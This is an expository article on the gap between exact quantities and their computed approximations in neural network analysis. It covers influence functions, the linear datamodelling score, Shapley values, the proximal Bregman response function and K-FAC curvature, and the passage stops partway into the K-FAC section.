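# When an Approximation Replaces the Exact Quantity: Influence Functions, Shapley Values and the Learning Coefficient in Large Neural Networks

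## Target quantities, estimators and approximations

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training examples. We can learn little from the trained weights alone about which examples mattered, which parts of an input drove a prediction, or how complex a solution the training found. To answer such questions, researchers have borrowed quantities from statistics and game theory. Influence functions, from robust statistics, estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted less in the loss. Fisher information measures how much a model's predicted probabilities change when its parameters change slightly. Shapley values divide a total score among the players who produced it, where the players can be training examples or input features.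 The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent that describes how quickly the volume of parameters with nearly minimal loss around a given minimum shrinks as the tolerance for excess loss goes to zero.

All four have exact definitions, but nobody can compute any of them exactly for a large network, mostly because the calculations are too large. Influence functions need the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with d² entries for d parameters. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that is tiny by current standards, the Hessian would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and take up about 60 petabytes at four bytes per entry. The work of inverting it grows as d³. Shapley values need a score for every subset of the players, and n players have 2ⁿ subsets. Grouping the data reduces the number of players, but often not by enough. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training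 Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) worked with 24 groups of training data, which have 16.8 million subsets, each requiring a network trained from scratch. They fitted and tuned their predictor on 1,024 of those subsets. Estimators of the LLC average over a posterior distribution, which weights all possible parameter settings by how well they fit the data. For a network with billions of parameters, that average is an integral in billions of dimensions, and a grid with only two values per parameter would have 2ᵈ points.

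### Three ways to miss a target

The *target quantity* is the quantity that the original theory defines and that the user wants to know. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as what the estimator is meant to recover, and distinguishes it from both the estimator and the algorithm. In ordinary statistics, the target has to be estimated because the population is unknown. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) notes that anyone who knew the population distribution could calculate the target directly. With large networks, the analyst often has the full training set and all the weights, but the exact calculation is too large to carry out.

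The *computed quantity* is what the algorithm returns as its sampling and numerical errors go to zero with its other settings held fixed. The idea is close to one in *What can be estimated?* (2019), which treats an estimator, in the limit of large samples, as a function of the whole distribution and no longer of one particular sample. An algorithm's miss then splits into two parts:

output − target quantity = (output − computed quantity) + (computed quantity − target quantity)

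More samples or compute shrink the first bracket. They leave the second alone.

Suppose an economist wants the mean household income of a town where nine households in ten earn 30,000 and one in ten earns 130,000. The mean is 40,000 and the standard deviation is 30,000. If she interviews 25 households at random, her average will typically be off by about 30,000/√25 = 6,000. With 2,500 households, it will typically be off by about 600. This error is *sampling error*, and the quantity she is estimating is the target itself.

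Suppose that her form records every income above 100,000 as 100,000. Her average settles at 37,000 and stays there however many more households she interviews. She can see that a tenth of the answers are at the cap. If tax records show that nobody in town earns more than 150,000, the shortfall is at most a tenth of 50,000, so the true mean lies between 37,000 and 42,000. This is *bias with a known bound*, and she can reduce it by raising the cap.

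Finally, suppose the interviewers went to the neighbouring town, where the mean is 55,000. Their average converges on 55,000, which is correct for that town, but the interviews place no limit on how far it lies from 40,000. This kind of gap is a *changed target*. More compute does not close it, because the algorithm is estimating a different, definable quantity.

The capped average is also a definable quantity, so the last two cases are less distinct than they look. The economist can treat it as an approximation to the town's mean only because the tax records bound the difference between the two. Without those records, the economist would have changed the target too. Even with a bound, the range it allows can be too wide to be useful.

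Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen (2023), in *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference*, coined the term "identity slippage" for estimating one quantity and then making claims that would be valid only for another. They distinguished it from choosing a bad estimator, because the calculation may be flawless and the error lies in how the result is described. Locher, Stensrud and Sarvet (2025), in *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables*, measured how often this happens in a review of 309 studies from leading journals of economics, political science, epidemiology and medicine. An instrumental variable can move people towards a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. Under the usual assumptions, it yields the average effect among the people whose treatment it changes, which may differ from the average effect in the whole population. Among the studies that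 estimated this narrower effect, 61% contained claims that fit some other quantity. The percentage depends on the reviewers' rules for sorting claims, and they concede that others might draw the rules differently.

In their re-analysis of a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, enrolment raised the share who saw a primary care doctor by 0.19 among people who enrolled because of the nudge. For the whole population, the same data are consistent with any effect from −0.29 to 0.42, so even its sign is uncertain. This example does not involve neural networks, but it suggests that a changed target can mislead trained researchers even in a field where both quantities have standard names.

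### Gradient, Hessian and curvature

Several of the approximations start from the shape of the loss around the trained parameters. The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and training moves the parameters against it. At a minimum every slope is zero, and the local shape depends on the second derivatives. The *Hessian* H is the matrix of these second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j moves. For any direction v of length one, vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along v. If H only scales v, so that Hv = λv, then v is an *eigenvector* and its *eigenvalue* λ is the curvature along v.

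Suppose a loss has two parameters, L(a, b) = ½(100a² + b²). Its gradient is (100a, b), and its Hessian has eigenvalues 100 along a and 1 along b. A step of 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 along a and by 0.005 along b. In general, the loss is flat to second order in a direction with a zero eigenvalue and curves downwards in a direction with a negative one.

Influence functions use the inverse of the Hessian, so the flattest directions affect the result most. If removing an example pushes on the parameters with strength 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the minimum shifts by 1/λ: by 0.01 along the steep direction above, by 1 along the shallow one, and by 10,000 if λ is 0.0001. A small error in a small eigenvalue therefore becomes a large error in the result, and if λ is 0, the Hessian has no inverse. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer,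 Then What is the Question?*, point out that a network's Hessian may well have zero or negative eigenvalues, especially if training stopped before it converged. Computing the influence function then requires altering the matrix before inverting it, which can change the target quantity.

### Leave-one-out retraining

For questions about training data the most direct target is *leave-one-out retraining*: train again without one example and measure how the model changes. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the influence of an example z on a measurement m, such as the loss on some test item, as

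influence of z = m(model trained on all the data) − m(model trained on the data without z)

With n examples, this takes n further training runs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has 50,000 training images, so even a modest image classifier must be retrained 50,000 times to complete the table.

Even that count is too low, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data generally give different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that a trained model is better thought of as one draw from a distribution. A single retraining without z mixes the effect of removing z with the effect of the run's random choices, and for one example among 50,000 the random choices may have much the larger effect. The usual remedy is to average over many random seeds (the numbers that fix those choices), which multiplies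 the number of training runs again.

### The linear datamodelling score

Because checking single removals takes so much computation, most researchers now test attribution scores on large removals. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the *linear datamodelling score* (LDS) for this test. An attribution method gives each training example a score for its effect on a chosen model output. The tester draws random subsets of equal size from the training data, often half of it, and trains a new model on each, preferably several times with different seeds. The method's prediction for each subset is the sum of its examples' scores. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over many test items. A value of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order.

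Suppose four training examples have scores A = 5, B = 3, C = 1 and D = 0, and the tester retrains the model on four subsets of two examples each. The output is the model's confidence margin on one test image.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| B, D | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| C, D | 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 4 |

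The rank differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves the LDS at 0.8, so the LDS does not measure whether predicted effects have the right size. Subtracting 4 from every score turns the scores of B, C and D negative but also leaves the LDS at 0.8, because each subset has two members and every sum drops by 8. Scores can therefore have a high LDS and still be wrong about whether an example helps or harms.

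Computing the LDS requires one training run for each seed on each subset. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and as many seeds as the budget allowed. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) built a reference bank of 12,000 training runs for a small image classifier (300 subsets with 40 seeds each) and one of 8,000 fine-tuning runs for GPT-2 small. They say that the computation required confines the LDS to small scales. A claim that a method keeps its LDS on a model a thousand times larger is therefore an extrapolation.

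The same work shows that the LDS as computed also differs from its target, which is the correlation with the *expected* output over all seeds. With R seeds per subset, leftover training noise multiplies the Pearson correlation by 1/√(1 + k/R), where k is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. Using more subsets does not remove this bias. Rank correlations shrink in a similar way if the data are roughly Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues estimated k at 3.43 for the median test image, so with five seeds, a common choice, a flawless method would score about 0.77. For BERT, a language model, on a question-answering task, k was only 0.19 and the factor is 0.98. Raw scores are therefore not comparable across the two tasks. Because the formula is known, the bias can be corrected, and doing so let them reproduce five-seed scores at the same accuracy with two to five times fewer retrainings.

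Summing Shapley values can predict outcomes poorly even when every value is exact. Heidari and colleagues describe four groups of data and a model that succeeds only if its training set includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry each group's Shapley value is 1/4, so the predicted outcome for any two groups is 1/2. Four of the six pairs actually succeed, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} fail. Because the prediction is the same for every pair, its correlation with the outcomes is undefined. The effect also appears in real retraining. On a task with eight data groups, one flexible predictor reached a rank correlation of 0.74 when it predicted subset outcomes directly, but 0.39 after the researchers reduced it to one score per group and summed the scores. A poor LDS may therefore reflect interactions between groups rather than badly estimated Shapley values.

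### What counts as a check

For each borrowed quantity, we can ask what the algorithm computes in place of the original definition, how researchers compared the result with the original, and what later work found that the number measures. Such comparisons tend to exist only for small problems. Heidari and colleagues measured the outcome for all 1,024 subsets of ten data groups, so they could compare approximate Shapley values with exact ones. Doing the same for their 24 groups would take 16.8 million training runs.

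When researchers cannot compare an approximation directly with the target quantity, they tend to rely on other evidence. Park and colleagues list some of these substitutes, such as inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye, which they call subjective and unreliable, or testing whether the scores help with a task like finding mislabelled data, where the result may depend heavily on the task. Success at such a task shows that the scores are useful for it, but not that they agree with the target quantity, since a score might pick out mislabelled images merely because their gradients are unusually large.

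Agreement with a redefined target is a separate finding from agreement with the original. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates for neural networks often match leave-one-out retraining poorly but closely match the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the parameters obtained by down-weighting one training example while keeping the model close to its current predictions and parameters. They call the main sources of the mismatch "gaps" and reserve "error" for the numerical approximations, because the gaps are differences between solutions to different problems. This is a changed target in the sense above, and they define the new target explicitly. A close match to the PBRF does not show that it is the right target, which depends on what the user wants to know.

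## Influence functions and the effect of removing a training example

An influence function uses a derivative to estimate how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. The analyst calculates how fast the trained parameters would move if the example counted slightly less in the loss, then extrapolates to the point where it does not count at all. Frank Hampel described the idea in 1974 as a tool of robust statistics, and R. Dennis Cook soon applied it to linear regression. The early applications were small. A 1980 study by Cook and Weisberg, for example, had 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

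### Deriving the influence function

Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples at parameters θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. To reduce the weight of one example z by an amount ε, subtract ε times its loss:

Q(θ, ε) = R(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

Each example enters the average with weight 1/n, so setting ε = 1/n deletes z. If r(ε) denotes the parameters that minimise Q, then r(0) is the model we have, and r(1/n) is the model that leave-one-out retraining would produce. The derivation estimates r(1/n) from r(0).

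1. Assume that R is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Then Q has exactly one minimum for each small ε, and r(ε) moves smoothly as ε changes.
2. Assume that training has converged, so that r(0) = θ̂ and every slope of R is zero there.
3. At each minimum the slopes of Q are zero: ∇R(r(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, r(ε)) = 0.
4. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The first term gives H r′(0), where H is the Hessian of R at θ̂. The second gives −∇L(z, θ̂), because its other part still carries a factor of ε. So H r′(0) = ∇L(z, θ̂).
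5. Use strong convexity again. It makes every eigenvalue of H positive, so H has an inverse and r′(0) = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
6. Follow this straight line from ε = 0 to ε = 1/n:

r(1/n) ≈ θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

To predict the change in the loss on a test item, multiply the predicted shift in the parameters by the gradient of the test loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive number means that deleting z would raise the test loss, so z was helping.

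If the assumptions hold, only the last extrapolation is approximate. For example, a model with one parameter θ and loss ½(θ − x)² for each data point x fits best when θ is the mean of the data. For the data 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, the mean is 5 and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the point 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, so the formula predicts that deleting it moves the mean by −5/5 = −1, to 4. The true mean of the other four points is 3.75. With n data points, the predicted shift in this model is always (n − 1)/n of the true one, so the error hardly matters with 50,000 examples.

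The shortfall matters more when many examples are removed at once. For the same model, the predicted shift from deleting k of the n training points is only (n − k)/n of the true shift, or half of it if k is half the data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that, on a range of datasets, predicted group effects correlated highly with the actual effects but consistently underestimated them. They also showed theoretically that neither result need hold in general. The linear datamodelling score would not detect a uniform shortfall because it compares only ranks.

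The inverse Hessian in the formula can change the sign of a training example's estimated influence as well as its size. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the resistance of the other training examples, so removing an example moves the model's parameters further in directions that the others hardly constrain. In their logistic regression that separates images of the digits 1 and 7, every training 7 appears to help the model recognise a test 7 if the inverse Hessian is left out, because pixel values are never negative and any two images overlap. Many of the training 7s turn out to be harmful when it is included.

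Influence functions work well for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which satisfies the assumptions. Koh and Liang trained such a model on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

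They also used influence to trace an error to its source. They removed 20 of the 24 children from a set of about 20,000 hospital records, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these, the four training children each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next patient. Reading the model's coefficients would not have shown this, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

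### What changes in a neural network

An ordinary neural network breaks the assumptions of this derivation. Its loss can have many minima, training often stops before reaching any of them, and the Hessian is too large to invert. What researchers usually compute instead is

θₛ + (1/n) (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ)

where θₛ stands for the weights at which training stopped and I is the identity matrix.

G is the *generalised Gauss-Newton matrix* (GGN). The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two terms, one from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and one from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. The GGN keeps only the first term, which is equivalent to treating the network as linear in its parameters. Suppose a network has one parameter θ and predicts θ², the correct answer is 1, and the loss is ½(θ² − 1)². The Hessian is 6θ² − 2 and the GGN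 is 4θ². At θ = 1, where the prediction is right, both equal 4. At θ = 0.5, the Hessian is −0.5 and the GGN is 1. The two matrices can therefore differ wherever the model still makes errors. The GGN has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

It can still have eigenvalues at or near zero, and this is the reason for λ, the *damping*. Write h for the curvature along one eigenvector. A push of strength 1 along it moves the exact minimum by 1/h and the damped answer by 1/(h + λ), so damping keeps a fraction h/(h + λ) of the exact response. With λ = 0.001:

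| Curvature h | Exact response | Damped response | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 990 | 0.01 |

The exact formula gives the flattest of these directions 10,000 times as much weight as the steepest, and damping reduces that ratio to 100. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the test loss is equally sensitive to both directions, example A pushes with strength 200 along the steep one, and example B pushes with strength 0.1 along the flat one. The exact scores are 2,000 for A and 10,000 for B, while the damped scores are 1,980 and 99. More computation does not restore the original order, so damping changes the target in the sense defined earlier. When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the curvature drops out and the ranking depends only on how well the gradients of the training example and the test item align.

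Stopping early causes a separate problem, because the slopes of the loss are not zero at θₛ and step 2 of the derivation fails. Koh and Liang's formula uses the Hessian, where later work uses the GGN. They showed that near a minimum it still approximates the effect of z on a single Newton step (a jump to the lowest point of a local quadratic approximation), up to a constant that is the same for every training example. They gave no such argument for weights far from a minimum.

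The last change is to avoid forming the inverse explicitly. An iterative solver finds the product of the inverse with one vector v, usually the gradient of the test loss. Each training example then requires only its own gradient and a dot product. The *conjugate gradients* method minimises ½tᵀ(G + λI)t − vᵀt over t, and the minimum is at t = (G + λI)⁻¹v. *LiSSA* (linear time stochastic second-order algorithm) starts from v, then repeatedly multiplies its current answer by the identity minus the curvature matrix and adds v. It estimates the curvature from a few random examples at each step. Along a direction with curvature 0.5, its answers are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct value of 2.

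LiSSA converges slowly in flat directions. After 5,000 steps it reaches about 99% of the correct response where the total curvature is 0.001, but only 5% where it is 0.00001. If the user has to divide the loss by 10 to make the series converge, the 99% drops to 39%. Bae and colleagues point out that stopping the solver early therefore acts like additional damping. However, running more steps reduces only the shortfall from stopping early, not the shortfall from λ.

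### Comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang tested their formula on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, using a Hessian with damping of 0.01 rather than the GGN. They trained the network on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps, but it had not converged. To measure how removing a training image changed the test loss, they continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps without that image. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but they tested only one tiny network and the highest-scoring images, and they did not retrain from scratch.

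Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this success extended. They first trained a network on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. The network was small enough for them to compute its Hessian exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights that adds curvature in every direction, the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation was 0.51. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Because the Hessian was exact, a poor solver cannot explain these failures.

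For larger networks they compared the 40 most influential training images for each test image. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the Spearman correlation was 0.87 for Koh and Liang's small network, 0.51 for LeNet, which has 44,000 parameters, and 0.22 for ResNet-50, which is much deeper. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.69 for LeNet and 0.36 for ResNet-50, and for a test image of median loss it was only 0.09 for ResNet-50. Removing weight decay lowered the small network's correlation on MNIST from 0.87 to 0.35 but raised that of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.69.

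Accuracy also varied with the choice of training examples. In the small network, the predictions were good for the images with the highest scores but much worse for images at the 30th percentile. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because any noise makes it hard to rank examples whose effects are small and nearly equal. The drop may not matter to a user who looks only at the top of the list, but it matters to someone who wants to total the effects of thousands of ordinary examples.

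On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues chose two test images and retrained a ResNet-50 without each of the 50 most influential training images. Every correlation was below 0.15. But they doubted their benchmark, because when they trained the original model on all the images for another two epochs (passes through the data), the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Each retraining run also lasted two epochs, so the effect of extra training could easily outweigh the effect of removing one image. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined the fragility experiments, with attention to the metrics and procedures used for validation.

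### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues split the mismatch into parts. They moved from retraining to the influence estimate one change at a time and measured how much each change shifted the network's outputs on the training data. In every setting, they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The "cold-start" runs lasted as long as the original run and used the same initial random weights and data order to limit the effect of chance. The other retraining runs started from the trained weights and lasted half as many epochs as the original run.

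| Component | The change | ResNet-20 on MNIST | Autoencoder on MNIST | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Start from the trained weights | 4.43 | 20.74 | 57.93 |
| Proximity gap | Penalise movement away from those weights (damping) | 4.06 | 14.33 | 30.76 |
| Non-convergence gap | Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the current predictions | 4.94 | 11.41 | 61.68 |
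| Linearisation error | Treat the network as linear and the loss as quadratic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| Solver error | Use LiSSA in place of the exact solution | 0.00 | 0.31 | 3.32 |

The models' outputs have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. For logistic regression, all five components were zero to three decimal places. In the networks, the gaps in the first three rows account for nearly all of the mismatch. The language model, a two-layer transformer, had the largest linearisation and solver errors relative to its gaps, but these errors made up only about a twentieth of the total.

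The version of retraining that remains after the first three changes is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

PBRF(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term penalizes changes to the network's current predictions. Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on training input xᵢ, and Dᵢ is a *Bregman divergence*, which is the loss at the new output minus the loss at the old output, minus the change predicted from the slope at the old output. With squared error this is ½(y − yₛ)², where y is the new output and yₛ the old one, so it does not depend on the correct label. If the label is 1 and the trained network outputs 0.7, ordinary retraining would keep pulling the output towards 1, whereas this term pulls it back to 0.7. The trained weights are therefore the exact minimum when ε = 0, even if training stopped early.

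The second term reduces the weight of z, and setting ε = 1/n corresponds to deleting z. The third term penalises distance from the trained weights. It uses the same λ as the damping because adding λ to every eigenvalue is equivalent to adding this penalty to the loss.

Bae and colleagues then correlated the changes in test loss that influence functions predicted with the changes under cold-start retraining, under warm-start retraining and under the PBRF. On a tenth of MNIST they found:

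| Model | Cold start (Pearson) | Warm start (Pearson) | PBRF (Pearson) | PBRF (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network with two hidden layers. Its cold-start value of −0.55 is not good evidence of a reversed relationship, because an appendix to the same paper gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. If each figure is based on 20 deletions, a correlation has to be above about 0.44 in absolute value before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Most of the retraining figures are below that threshold, and the PBRF figures are far above it. LeNet's Spearman value of 0.52 is a concern, though, because users of influence functions usually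 want a ranking. A few deletions with large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the others are largely in the wrong order.

### What agreement with the PBRF tests

Some of this agreement follows from how the PBRF is defined. Bae and colleagues defined it by adding the features of the influence calculation to retraining, and they proved that the damped GGN formula is the exact solution of a linearised PBRF. Comparing influence estimates with the PBRF can therefore reveal only errors from linearisation and from the solver.

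In their experiments, increasing the damping term λ reduced both the linearisation error and the solver error, because a larger λ keeps the parameters closer to θₛ and makes the matrix easier to invert. It also widened the proximity gap. An analyst could therefore raise λ and match the PBRF more closely while moving further away from retraining, and comparing the estimate with the PBRF would not reveal this.

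Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) state the match more strongly in *Steering by Influence*, a paper on changing a language model's behaviour by shifting its internal activations. They write that the damped GGN formula is "the exact influence to" the PBRF. This is correct if "influence" means the derivative at ε = 0. At θₛ, the Bregman term's second derivative is exactly G, because the part that involves the network's own curvature is multiplied by a difference in slopes that is zero there. The derivative of the PBRF is therefore (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θₛ), even for a nonlinear network. But the formula does not give the exact PBRF for an actual deletion, where ε = 1/n, because the response can be nonlinear between 0 and 1/n. The linearisation error of 5.00 in the small language model measures that nonlinearity. Bae and colleagues also found that the error rose sharply as they removed larger shares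 of the training data. Dixon and colleagues compute their scores with a factored approximation to G, so those scores are not the exact derivative either.

Influence functions still do not reliably predict what would happen if someone deleted an example and retrained the model from scratch. Their estimates can have a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF while their correlation with cold-start retraining is close to zero or negative.

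Influence estimates agree better with the results of a narrower retraining experiment. Bae and colleagues argue that when training has stopped early, warm-start retraining mostly measures the effect of training for longer, rather than the effect of removing one example. They therefore continued training once with all the data and once without z, and took the difference. Across two regression datasets and two image datasets, this difference had correlations of 0.52, 0.92, 0.73 and 0.69 with the influence estimates, compared with 0.24, 0.44, 0.21 and 0.05 for ordinary warm-start retraining. So influence functions do carry information about the result of real retraining, provided that the retraining starts from the trained weights, is short and is compared with a control run on all the data. The extra training that complicated Basu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment would affect both runs here,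 so much of its effect would cancel.

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa and colleagues, 2023) concludes that influence predictions become less accurate as training continues, even when training involves no randomness, because the parameters of the altered and unaltered runs can drift apart. For example, in a direction with curvature −0.1, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies any small difference between two runs by 1.01 at each step. The difference is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000, by which point a straight-line extrapolation from the starting weights is useless. Training with random batches adds another source of divergence. Schioppa and colleagues still found the scores useful over short periods of training, and reported that a few further training steps on influential examples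 could correct a model's wrong predictions.

Bae and colleagues reply to the wider objection by arguing that most users do not need to predict the result of retraining. Someone searching for mislabelled data wants a list of suspicious examples. To test this use, they gave random labels to 10% of the examples in their MNIST subset and ranked all the examples by self-influence, the predicted effect of removing an example on the loss for that same example. With scores from either influence functions or the PBRF itself, inspecting the top 20% of the list uncovered more than 80% of the bad labels, compared with the roughly 20% that checking the same number of examples at random would find.

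That supports the use, but random checking is an easy baseline to beat. A mislabelled example tends to have a high loss, so sorting by loss alone might do nearly as well. Koh and Liang had compared influence with loss for spam detection, after flipping a random tenth of the labels on 4,147 training emails, and influence did better. But their model was a logistic regression, for which influence functions approximate retraining anyway. Neither experiment shows how much the curvature term adds for a neural network.

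### Tests on language models

Retraining a language model even once takes a lot of compute, so the PBRF is an attractive target. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a 2026 study of how such models learn grammar, openly adopts it. The study interprets a sentence's score as the response of the model's grammatical preferences to giving that sentence more weight, and explicitly not as a direct prediction of retraining without it. It also normalises the scores to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking, so they measure relative influence and not the size of any effect.

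Whether these scores are useful in practice is less clear. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested them on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition itself, since a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. Bae and colleagues' decomposition covers the first two problems. The third would also apply to the PBRF wherever users treat a change in parameters as a proxy for a change in behaviour. The defence that users seldom need exact retraining does not address these results, because the study tested whether the scores were useful on tasks.

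Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, again used retraining as the test, this time with whole sets of examples. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using controlled splits of the data, and tested three approximations of the Hessian on linguistic phenomena and factual knowledge. On average, the examples with high influence were relevant to the model's output, but they did not always contain the grammatical construction or fact in question. The proportion and kind of relevant examples also differed between the linguistic and factual settings. A researcher who assumes that the top-ranked examples all state the fact will therefore sometimes be mistaken, even where removing those examples would change what the model has learned.

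## EK-FAC curvature in influence functions for large models

LiSSA often takes thousands of steps to approximate the product of (G + λI)⁻¹ with the gradient of a test item. Each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole process has to be repeated for every test item. Another approach replaces G with a matrix of a simpler form, which can be inverted once and reused. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) are two such matrices. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC in 2015 to speed up training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

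Four successive approximations lead from the exact Hessian to K-FAC: the GGN, a GGN with a separate block for each layer, an EK-FAC approximation of each block, and finally K-FAC. Each step loses information that fitting the final matrix to more data does not recover.

### From the Hessian to one block per layer

The GGN leaves out the second of the Hessian's two terms:

H − G = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ eᵢₖ ∇²fₖ(θ, xᵢ)

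where fₖ is the network's k-th output and eᵢₖ is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to that output. With cross-entropy loss, eᵢₖ is the predicted probability of class k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. As in the earlier one-parameter example, the term vanishes if every prediction is exactly right. Reaching a minimum of the loss is not enough, since the errors on different examples only have to balance there. The term also vanishes if the outputs are linear in the parameters, which is roughly true of very wide networks trained with a small learning rate.

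In networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, the Hessian and the GGN agree on the block for each single layer, because the term the GGN omits involves only pairs of weights in different layers. For example, the second derivative of the output w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) is zero in w₁ alone and in w₂ alone, but the mixed derivative in w₁ and w₂ can be nonzero.

The next replacement sets every entry of G that links two different layers to zero:

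G ≈ diag(G₁, G₂, …, G_L)

A computer can then invert each block separately. With ten layers of equal size, this takes a hundredth of the computation. The result is exact only if the entries between layers were already zero. This means that, on average over the data, changes in one layer do not move the outputs in the same way as changes in another.

In practice, weights in different layers often interact. Suppose a network has two layers of one weight each, f = w₁w₂x, with squared error, x = 1 and both weights at 1. Raising w₁ slightly and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the GGN has zero curvature in that direction. It has curvature 2 in the direction that raises both weights equally. The block-diagonal version ignores the interaction between layers and has curvature 1 in both directions. With damping of 0.01, a push of strength 1 in the zero-curvature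 direction moves the weights by 100 under the full GGN, but by only 0.99 under the block-diagonal version.

Some theory supports ignoring the links between layers. With cross-entropy loss, these links tend to shrink as training makes the predictions more confident, and at random initialisation they become small relative to the blocks when there are many output classes. However, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, point out that this support comes from networks with a single hidden layer. In their measurements, the share of the GGN between layers grew strongly with depth.

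### Factoring the block for a layer

Even a single block is too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries. K-FAC exploits the fact that the gradient for one weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the gradient at the unit it feeds. If a is the list of activations entering the layer and g the list of gradients at its outputs, then

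Gₗ = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ]

where E is the average over the data and ⊗ is the *Kronecker product*, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times a full copy of the second. The gradients here are for outputs drawn at random from the model's own predictions, not for the training labels. With those draws, the average equals the GGN for the usual regression and classification losses.

K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages:

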